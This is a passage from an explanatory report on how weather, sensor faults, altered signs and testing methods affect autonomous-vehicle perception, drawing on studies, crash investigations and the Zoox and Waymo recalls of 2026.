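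Filtering out the flakes raised scores on the Michigan recordings, so the flakes did do some harm. But cars in heavy snow also returned more points. Yang and Bos attribute this to snow that had settled on the cars, making them bigger and their surfaces less shiny. Smooth paint reflects a slanting pulse away like a mirror, whereas snow scatters some of it back to the sensor. Yang and Bos studied only cars. A pedestrian collects much less snow, so the flakes may lower scores for pedestrians without any extra points to compensate.

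### Radar

Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Lidar has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the smallest droplets, which scatter it strongly. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a simulated camera and lidar, detection improved at every fog density. However, they did not add the effects of fog to the radar data, so the result depends on how little fog affects real radar.

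Radar's main weakness is that it cannot separate objects that are close together. One of the radars on Wang, Yang and colleagues' car could distinguish directions 1.25 degrees apart, compared with 0.2 degrees for the car's lidar. At 50 metres, those angles correspond to gaps of 1.1 metres and 17 centimetres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it into one radar echo. Radar also picks up clutter (unwanted echoes from objects such as guard rails and manhole covers), and signals that bounce off several surfaces can make objects appear where there are none. Many systems reduce clutter by ignoring echoes from stationary objects, which can also remove a stopped vehicle.

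### Misaligned sensors and missing data

A car can combine its sensors' data wrongly even when each sensor works properly. Fusion depends on knowing exactly where every sensor points, and an error of one degree shifts the estimated position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. Poor calibration causes a lasting pointing error, and a speed bump can cause a brief one.

Sensors also lose data because of loose cables, overloaded computers or ice. The loss is not always obvious. A camera that keeps sending its last frame delivers a sharp but outdated picture. A lidar records no point when its pulse goes into open sky or when fog or a dark surface absorbs it. Software that treats missing points as free space will therefore make more mistakes in bad weather.

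### Several disturbances at once

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST studied what happens when disturbances coincide in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more ways to hide or alter the sign.

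Five detectors each gave a confidence, from 0 to 1, that the camera image contained a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues took the mean of the five confidences and used their standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. If three detectors output 0.9 and two output 0, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and remain at or above 0.75 after that.

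The detectors passed easily in clear weather with nothing in front of the sign, and in many other scenarios as well. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun did the most harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight simulated failures in detail:

| Sign | Weather and light | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence became reliably high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind an ambulance | clear day | about 0 | about 13 m |
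| Behind an ambulance | rain, night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Behind an ambulance | cloud and rain, day | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Behind an ambulance | cloud, rain and fog, night | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Behind a tree | heavy cloud and rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered | clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered | clear, "glare" | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered | thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

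The ambulance hid only part of the sign, but it caused most of the delay in recognition in the first four rows. Adding rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. Fog had a stronger effect on the altered sign, where fog and a low sun cut confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. The glare case is weak evidence about glare because the simulated sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night.

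The rain results are worse than they look because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance throughout. For a driver with a one-second reaction time, their formula gives a stopping distance of 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet. A car that recognises the sign at 12 metres in the rain is therefore almost 40 metres too late.

Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. In the rainy night scenario it climbed to 0.68, then fell to 0.55 three metres further on. It also fell when a person drove a real car towards a partly hidden sign at about 10 mph. Mean confidence was high from 28 metres to about 12, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at 7. Software that had begun to brake for the sign might have stopped braking during the drop.

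Disagreement between the detectors often accompanied a failure, but they could also all fail together. In a second real drive, at 25 mph, all five detectors output almost zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. Because they had all missed the sign, the standard deviation of their outputs was tiny, and a car that relied only on disagreement would have had no warning.

The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, not driving data, and they worked from a single camera without a map. Vassilev and colleagues report selected cases but don't give the share of scenarios that failed. So the study is useful for finding dangerous combinations, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robotaxi would miss a stop sign.

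### Smoke on a city street

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, drove into the scene of a fire. The company describes the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed it off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator, and the emergency crew put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

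Zoox found no similar event in its records, but it recalled all 105 vehicles that used the software. It strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires and had released an update by 15 July. A week before the recall became public, the top US car safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

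NHTSA's letter to Zoox, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes software that may fail to detect the smoke itself, rather than objects behind it, and so let the car enter an area of low visibility. An obstacle detector that finds nothing gives the same output in smoke as on an empty road, so the car also needs an estimate of how far it can see. Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility point to the same need. Zoox left the cause field blank, so it is unclear from the filing whether perception missed the smoke or a later stage failed to act on it.

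### Signs that somebody has altered

Fog, dusk and dirt are natural perturbations. Their frequency doesn't depend much on how well a detector handles them, so engineers can estimate it and weight their tests accordingly. Someone who alters a sign to confuse a detector chooses a change because the detector handles it badly. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, and a worst-case measure of robustness makes more sense than an average. Ordinary graffiti is deliberate, but engineers can treat it like weather because it isn't meant to fool software.

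Most research on deliberate changes concerns vision models in general. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviewed 237 papers, of which only 79 dealt specifically with autonomous systems. Researchers have repeatedly shown that printed patterns on a real sign can make a research model miss or misread it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign reader, in real driving conditions.

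Published methods for hiding traffic signs from recognition systems have worked less well on commercial cars than in the original papers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such methods on four recent cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and method, three times each. Two combinations, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the altered signs mainly on other research models.

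One likely reason is that the researchers had to design the patterns on models they could inspect, and a manufacturer's model may respond to different features. Wang, Xie and colleagues point to another reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when it had been visible for only a second and then out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work every time the car might detect it. If a pattern works on 90% of detection attempts, and the attempts are independent, it works on 20 in a row only 12% of the time. Successive attempts are not really independent, so the true figure is probably higher. A drawback of this memory is that it also preserves false detections.

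However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every altered sign and the car that failed had it. The tests were also narrow, with the cars driven at 5 mph in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park. They show that a high success rate against a research model is a poor predictor of success against a commercial car, but commercial cars may still be vulnerable to altered signs, since the two failures were completely repeatable.

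### How realistic is simulated weather?

Researchers simulate weather because they cannot control the real thing. Panwar and colleagues point out that light and traffic also change when real fog arrives, and that there is usually no recording of the same scene in clear air for comparison. A simulator can add fog to a scene and keep everything else the same.

Simulated weather may not affect detectors as real weather does, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues' camera detector scored 7.9 in real fog but between 22.7 and 30.6 in simulated fog, depending on the simulator. Their lidar detector scored 54.1 in real light snow but only 15.1 to 33.2 in simulated snow. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the simulated fog was much too mild for cameras and the simulated snow too harsh for lidar.

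But the real and simulated scenes did not match, and the radar results suggest that this affected the scores. The two radars scored 32.6 and 25.1 in light snow, but only 9.0 and 2.7 in the real fog. Fog barely affects radar, so the fog recordings were probably harder for other reasons, which may also explain some of the camera's low score.

Other errors come from physics that simulators leave out. Snow simulators mostly model flakes in the air and not snow on cars, so they predict a steady decline where Yang and Bos found an improvement. Fog simulators often calculate everything from visibility. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), for example, derives both attenuation and backscatter from it. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that backscatter also depends on droplet size. Bijelic and colleagues' measurements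 support this, at least for very thick fog. At a visibility of about 13 metres, all four lidars did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones.

Imperfect simulated weather can still be useful for training. Panwar and colleagues found that training a detector on foggy data worked better than using software to remove the fog first, and that training on several fog densities worked better than training on one. Both training and testing used simulated fog, so the gains may be smaller on real roads. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the benefit of training on synthetic weather shrinks as the amount of synthetic data grows, and that models eventually begin to lose what they learned earlier.

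A fog chamber is a compromise, with real droplets at a density the tester controls. But even the French chamber was too short to measure the lidars' range in lighter fog, where a car is likely to be going faster and needs to detect objects from further away.

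## When a perception error becomes an accident

The case for investing in robust perception rests on three claims: models with better robustness scores make fewer errors on the road, fewer perception errors lead to fewer wrong moves by the car, and fewer wrong moves lead to fewer accidents. Taori and colleagues' results weaken the first claim, because robustness to synthetic damage was a poor predictor of robustness on natural images. Whether an error leads to a crash depends on much outside the model, including the car's speed, its brakes and the software that uses the model's output.

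### How much range a car needs

A car that detects an obstacle travels some distance before its brakes act and some more while it slows down. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a,

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (45 mph), with a delay of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 20 + 33 = 53 metres to stop. Suppose dirt on a sensor cuts the range at which the car detects a stationary obstacle from 200 metres to 100. The car can still stop with 47 metres to spare. If the range falls to 45 metres, the car travels 20 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 25, and hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 25) = 10 m/s.

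| Detection range | Impact speed when driving at 20 m/s | Impact speed when driving at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | none | none |
| 100 m | none | 7.7 m/s |
| 60 m | none | 23.2 m/s |
| 45 m | 10 m/s | 26.8 m/s |
| 30 m | 16.7 m/s | 30 m/s |

A car can become more dangerous even when its detector becomes more robust. If engineers extend the detector's range from 60 to 100 metres, and the company then lets the car drive at 30 m/s instead of 20, the car can no longer always stop in time, as it could before.

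Position matters as well as distance. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues used this to save computing power in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026). Their system places an imaginary object at each point on a grid ahead of the car and checks whether the braking software would respond to it. The points where it would respond form a corridor whose length depends on the car's speed. The system runs a high-resolution detector only on that corridor and on any objects the car is already braking for. In about 98% of frames from three collections of recorded driving, it chose the same action as a detector that examined the whole picture, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. Most of the picture therefore had no bearing on whether to brake. But the 98% measures agreement between the two detectors, so an object that both missed does not lower it.

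Standard detection scores don't account for this. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they treat all errors equally, so missing a car parked across the road counts as much as missing a child in front of the bumper. It proposes scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision, and separating false detections from misses.

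### The same errors on a recording and on a street

Most robustness tests use recordings, where the model's output has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so changes what the sensors record next, which can correct an error or make it worse. Suppose one steering network points a car one degree too far left and one degree too far right in alternate frames, while another always points it one degree too far left. On a recording, both have the same mean squared error. At 20 km/h, the first car hardly leaves its line, but the second drifts sideways by about 10 centimetres a second until something makes it steer back.

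*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat in Munich. It used 41 camera perturbations at five severities and 31 lidar perturbations at three. The camera perturbations came from a library described in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025). The highest severity in that library is just below the point where the researchers could no longer understand the scene.

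The car had two separate driving systems. One was a small end-to-end network, based on a 2016 design, that steered using camera images. The other used lidar and worked in stages. Its detector used geometric rules to group nearby points into objects and had no learned component, so the lidar results are not specific to machine learning.

Lambertenghi and colleagues first ran all 298 combinations of perturbation and severity on a two-minute recording. They then repeated the runs on the car's own computers to see which perturbations were fast enough to apply while driving. Five camera perturbations were too slow, as were 11 lidar perturbations at their slowest. One snow simulation took about 35 seconds per point cloud, when the limit was a fifth of a second. The team therefore wrote simpler simulations of rain, fog and snow, which delete distant points at random and add false ones near the car.

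In the third stage, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with no lane markings and with parked cars partly blocking the lane. They tested each perturbation at its highest severity first and tried lower severities only if the car failed. These 119 drives, plus 30 for a retrained network, bring the total to 745 test runs.

The table shows some of the mismatches. "Steering error" is the mean squared difference between the network's commands on the altered and unaltered pictures, and "detections kept" is the share of the original lidar detections that remained. Both are averages over all severities.

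| Perturbation | Effect on the recording | Result in the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | steering error 0.80 | finished at the highest severity |
| Camera: glass blur | steering error 0.23 | steered too sharply at the three highest severities |
| Camera: high-pass filter | steering error 0.10 | collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
| Lidar: random thinning of points | 74% of detections kept | finished at the highest severity |
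| Lidar: another method of thinning | 97% of detections kept | collision at two of three severities |
| Lidar: uniform noise on objects | 97% of detections kept | collision at all three severities |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | failed at all three severities, two of them collisions |

A "collision" here means contact with a stationary obstacle such as a parked car. Seven of the lidar perturbations tested on the road had left more than 90% of detections intact at every severity, but four of those seven still caused collisions.

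The recordings were of some use in predicting which perturbations would make the car fail on the road. Six of the camera perturbations that the team tried on the road had an average steering error above 1, and all six made the car fail at three or more severities. Glass blur, JPEG compression and pasted-on objects also made it fail at three or more severities, although their errors were only between 0.23 and 0.35. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. An engineer who used the recordings to pick the five most dangerous combinations of camera perturbation and severity would have missed all five of the worst on the road.

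These results come from one car on one street, at a speed where stopping distances are short. Judging by the number of drives, the team tried nearly every combination only once, so some results in the table may be due to chance. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because the mismatches run in both directions and appear in two very different driving systems.

### Better offline scores

Steering error and surviving detections are crude measures, and a better one might predict driving more accurately. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives three reasons why common offline measures do badly. Recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, so an average hides what the model does in an emergency. A given distance from the human driver's path counts the same whether the next lane is empty or occupied. And small errors build up once the model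 is driving.

Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of a driving model in the CARLA simulator. Two measures that had looked promising in earlier, simpler tests had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the simulator's driving score, and the best existing measure reached 0.61. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised this modestly, to 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its output varied. They also tested small robot vehicles, and on longer outdoor routes an unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one.

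Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, combined published results and found that one offline measure tracked closed-loop driving scores much more closely than another. Distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with those scores across seven methods, too weak to distinguish from chance. A score combining collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. This is good evidence that the choice of offline measure matters, though eight methods is a small sample.

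An offline score can predict a closed-loop benchmark ranking very well without predicting which car is least likely to hit someone, because the closed-loop driving score also penalises slow driving. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. The method with the best offline collision result came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

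### Errors that come and go

The Munich lidar collisions are puzzling because the detector still found about 97% of the objects. Part of the explanation may be that this figure does not count false detections, so it would not fall if noise created a false obstacle in the road. Parked cars also briefly vanished from the detector's output and reappeared during the drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this may have kept the planner from settling on a path around them, but they did not test the idea by smoothing the detections, so it remains a plausible interpretation.

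An average error rate doesn't show when the errors happen. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames over 20 seconds, and the misses are isolated frames, a tracker can usually fill the gaps. With the same error rate, the misses could instead be consecutive, leaving the pedestrian undetected for two seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres. Even isolated errors are harmless only if the tracker fills the gaps, and in Tempe the software instead disregarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

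According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software normally predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software discarded those positions whenever the label changed, which left it with at most a goal to predict from. The car travelled about 22 metres while the pedestrian's label alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown". A constant label, even a wrong one, would have let the software build up a record of her sideways movement.

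Uber later replayed the sensor data through the new version of its software, which keeps an object's earlier positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay does not isolate the effect of keeping her earlier positions, because the new version also classified her correctly and contained other changes.

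A second simulation suggests that the car could have avoided her without detecting her earlier. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system detected that she was on a collision path at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had first found her, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Even so, it suggests that braking after a late detection could have protected her better than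 an early detection that the software misused.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not perception, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A more robust detector might have prevented this crash, but so might an attentive operator or the emergency brake that Volvo had already fitted.

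### Retraining on damaged pictures

The best evidence that a more robust model can make a car safer also comes from Munich. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their steering network on its original pictures plus a copy of each, altered by a randomly chosen perturbation at a random severity. They then tested the original and retrained networks on the full street three times in each of five conditions, this time without altering the sensor data.

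| Condition | Original network: routes completed | Retrained network: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In glare, the original network had a collision in every run, twice within the first 14% of the route. The retrained network stayed closer to the normal path in all five conditions, including normal weather, so the extra robustness did not reduce its accuracy there.

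The retrained network completed all 12 difficult runs, compared with 1 of 12 before, which suggests that perturbations need not look realistic to be useful in training. The result does not show how the network would perform elsewhere, since both versions had trained on this street. The training perturbations also included artificial glare and raindrops, so those two conditions were not entirely new to the retrained network.

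The raindrop results show that a network can pass a test with artificial perturbations, even in a moving car, and still fail in the real conditions the test imitates. The original network finished its drive with simulated raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three times with real ones. The comparison is not exact, because the later route was longer and the drives took place on different days.

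### Correcting perception for the controller

Another approach is to design the controller to allow for perception errors. In the work on proofs described earlier, Wang, Huang and colleagues proposed doing this in two steps. A verifier first calculates how far the network's estimate could be from the truth. A second calculation then finds every state the vehicle could reach in the next few moments given that error. If all of those states are safe, the vehicle is safe for that period. They could not yet run both steps on one realistic system, so they demonstrated them separately, the first on a small network that read handwritten digits.

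*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) learns the errors of perception networks from data instead of analysing the networks' insides. Its example is a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Two networks estimate the distance to the car in front, the position in the lane and the angle to the lane. The researchers collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values in 20 kinds of weather and used them to train another network, which takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it.

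While the car is driving, the software picks the riskiest state in that set and passes it to the controller. If perception estimates that the car in front is 40 metres away, and the set runs from 28 to 46 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 28 metres.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions:

1. With perfect perception, the controller always keeps the car within a safe region R. From any state in R, its next action leads to another state in R.
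2. The set of possible states always includes the true one. They call this conformance.
3. Any action that keeps a riskier state within R also keeps a less risky state within R.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the car's true state is in R. By conformance, the true state is also in the set, so the riskiest state in the part of the set within R is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's action is safe for that state, and by the third assumption it is also safe for the true state. The car therefore stays in R, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

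The team tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54, which supports the first assumption. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and left its lane or hit the car in front in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and these journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

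In the logs of the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state fell outside the set at least once. If the shortest distance in the set is 28 metres but the car in front is 22 metres away, the controller brakes too late and the proof no longer applies. On test data the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, so it was wrong in about one of every 11 readings. A car takes many readings a second, so a guarantee that depends on the set being right every time will rarely hold for a whole journey. Many of the 33 rescued scenarios may have depended on spare room between the cars as well as on the theorem.

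Wider sets would contain the truth more often but make the car more hesitant, and a very wide set might force it to stop. Letting the width vary can limit this hesitancy. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that perception errors are often larger in some states than in others, so a single bound for all of them is needlessly cautious. However, no width protects against conditions missing from the data, so sets learned in rain and fog may be wrong in smoke.

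The third assumption can fail too. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk with distance from the centre of the lane, but cars near the left and right edges can be equally risky and need opposite steering. If the set includes both positions, a correction chosen for the wrong one pushes the car out of its lane. Braking has a similar problem. Acting as if the car in front were closer is safe in their simulation, which counts only lane departures and collisions with that car, but on a busy road it could cause a collision from behind.

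The results also differed between controllers. With the same perception networks and correction, one steering controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6.

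## The conditions a system is built for

No test or proof of perception covers every condition, so developers state in advance where and when they mean a system to work. These conditions are the system's operational domain, which driving standards call the operational design domain (ODD). Most of the car industry uses the definition in SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. According to ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for carmakers, the definition covers weather, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, whatever the current conditions are, so even a parked car can leave its ODD when fog rolls in.

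### Writing the domain down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, gives developers a common list of attributes for describing a domain. It groups them into scenery (roads, junctions and anything else that stays put), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements, which include other road users and the vehicle itself. A short specification for an imaginary driverless shuttle in a harbour town might look like this:

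| Group | Attribute | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | the mapped loop between station and ferry terminal |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | no roadworks |
| Environment | Visibility | at least 50 m |
| Environment | Rain | up to 10 mm an hour; above 4 mm, top speed 20 km/h |
| Environment | Light | daylight, or night on lit streets |
| Environment | Connectivity | working data link to the control room |
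| Dynamic elements | Other road users | cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians; no trams |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's speed | up to 30 km/h |

ISO asks for objective boundaries, such as visibility of "at least 50 m", which can be checked with the right instrument, rather than "light fog", which people can interpret differently. With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 20 metres to stop from 30 km/h. The 50-metre limit leaves less margin than these figures suggest, because a lidar's range in fog can be much shorter than the visibility, as Bijelic and colleagues found.

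The table does not mention smoke, floodwater or a loose horse. A specification therefore needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. Either everything unlisted is outside the domain, or everything not excluded is inside. The first rule is safer, but it only helps if the shuttle detects the horse. Both ISO and ASAM accept that no list of attributes will be complete. ISO concludes that a vehicle needs a fallback, such as stopping, for when it leaves its domain.

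Permits can be much less detailed than this. The CPUC, California's public utilities regulator, once described where and when Waymo could run driverless test cars by listing cities, a maximum speed limit of 65 mph, and operation at all hours.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

ISO distinguishes a system's domain from its target domain, which is the conditions where someone plans to use it. The two differed considerably when Google tested a model in Thailand that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Its developers had designed it to reject poor-quality photographs to reduce the risk of a wrong answer.

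Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 photographs and the system rejected 393, or 21%. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but most clinics had no room nurses could darken properly. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which frustrated nurses who thought the photographs were readable.

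Rejecting these pictures was probably safer than grading them. The system detected that it was outside its domain and used a fallback, as ISO wants a car to do. But the fallback took up patients' time and made them travel, which an accuracy score based only on accepted pictures would not reflect. The developers could have found much of the problem without the model, by taking a camera to the clinics and looking at the pictures.

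### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

A system can also cause harm inside its domain when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on what carmakers call the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that come from a design's limitations or from foreseeable misuse. The Tempe crash is an example. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, and each of the four groups calls for different work:

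| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Test that the system still handles them after every change | No repair needed; finding one adds to the evidence |
| **Hazardous** | Improve the design or narrow the domain, then test again | Search for them through analysis, simulation and driving |

The aim is to identify unknown hazards and then make them safe. Heavy smoke, for example, was apparently an unknown hazard for Zoox until one of its cars drove into the scene of a fire. The company then updated its software to handle smoke safely.

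Nobody can count the unknown hazards, but a company can show that it searched hard for them and that new discoveries became rare. The standard therefore requires a case that the remaining risk is acceptable, not proof that it is zero.

### A million combinations

Even when the conditions are known, there can be too many combinations to test. Ten factors, such as rain, light and road surface, with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody could drive all of these on real roads, but a thousand computers could simulate them in under four days at five minutes per test. Ten factors is not many, though, and twenty would give 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same computers about ten thousand years. Four levels are also very coarse, and a detector can fail between two of them, as one network did in Paterson and colleagues' haze tests.

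Combinatorial testing is a compromise that covers every small group of conditions instead of every full combination. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors. For example, a drive at night in heavy rain on a worn road tests night with rain, night with a worn road, and rain with a worn road. Covering all 720 combinations therefore takes at least 16 tests, and software can find a set of about thirty that does so.

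Those thirty tests are not guaranteed to cover interactions of three or more factors. They include at most 3,600 of the 7,680 possible combinations of three levels, and at most 12% of the combinations of four. If a detector misses pedestrians only when it is dark, the road is wet and the lens is dirty, the set will more likely than not omit that combination.

How well testing pairs of conditions works depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures it examined in conventional software, and none needed more than six. That is a good reason to test pairs in ordinary code, but the finding may not carry over to learned components, which have no written rules for particular conditions. Even a full set of combinations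 would describe little of how other road users move, and a test that passes with one pedestrian may fail with another.

### The long tail

Some situations are too rare or odd for anyone to have included them among the conditions a system is built for. Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each is very unlikely on a given day, but there are so many kinds that a fleet of cars keeps encountering them.

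Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs once in ten million miles. A car then meets one of them every thousand miles on average. A million miles of testing will produce about 1,000 such events, of about 950 different kinds. If engineers fix all of those perfectly, the car will still meet an unfixed kind about every 1,100 miles. Real situations vary in frequency, so early testing removes the common ones and achieves more than in this example, but progress slows once mostly rare ones are left.

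The test record gives some indication of how much is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of past events whose kind has occurred exactly once. In this example, about 905 of the 1,000 events would be the only one of their kind, which gives an estimate of 90%. This is correct, since the tests have found only a tenth of the kinds. The method works only if conditions stay the same and somebody notices every event, including those that end harmlessly.

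Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned situations of this sort. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked the officer from view.

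### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are fairly common, but they vary so much that a car can handle most of them and still misread some. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests as preparation. According to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup.

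In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the problem to two causes. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing does not report how often each happened, so better perception might have prevented all of the entries into construction zones or only some. The update addressed both causes and also slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo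 began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and in late July *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that its robotaxis were about to return to Bay Area freeways.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

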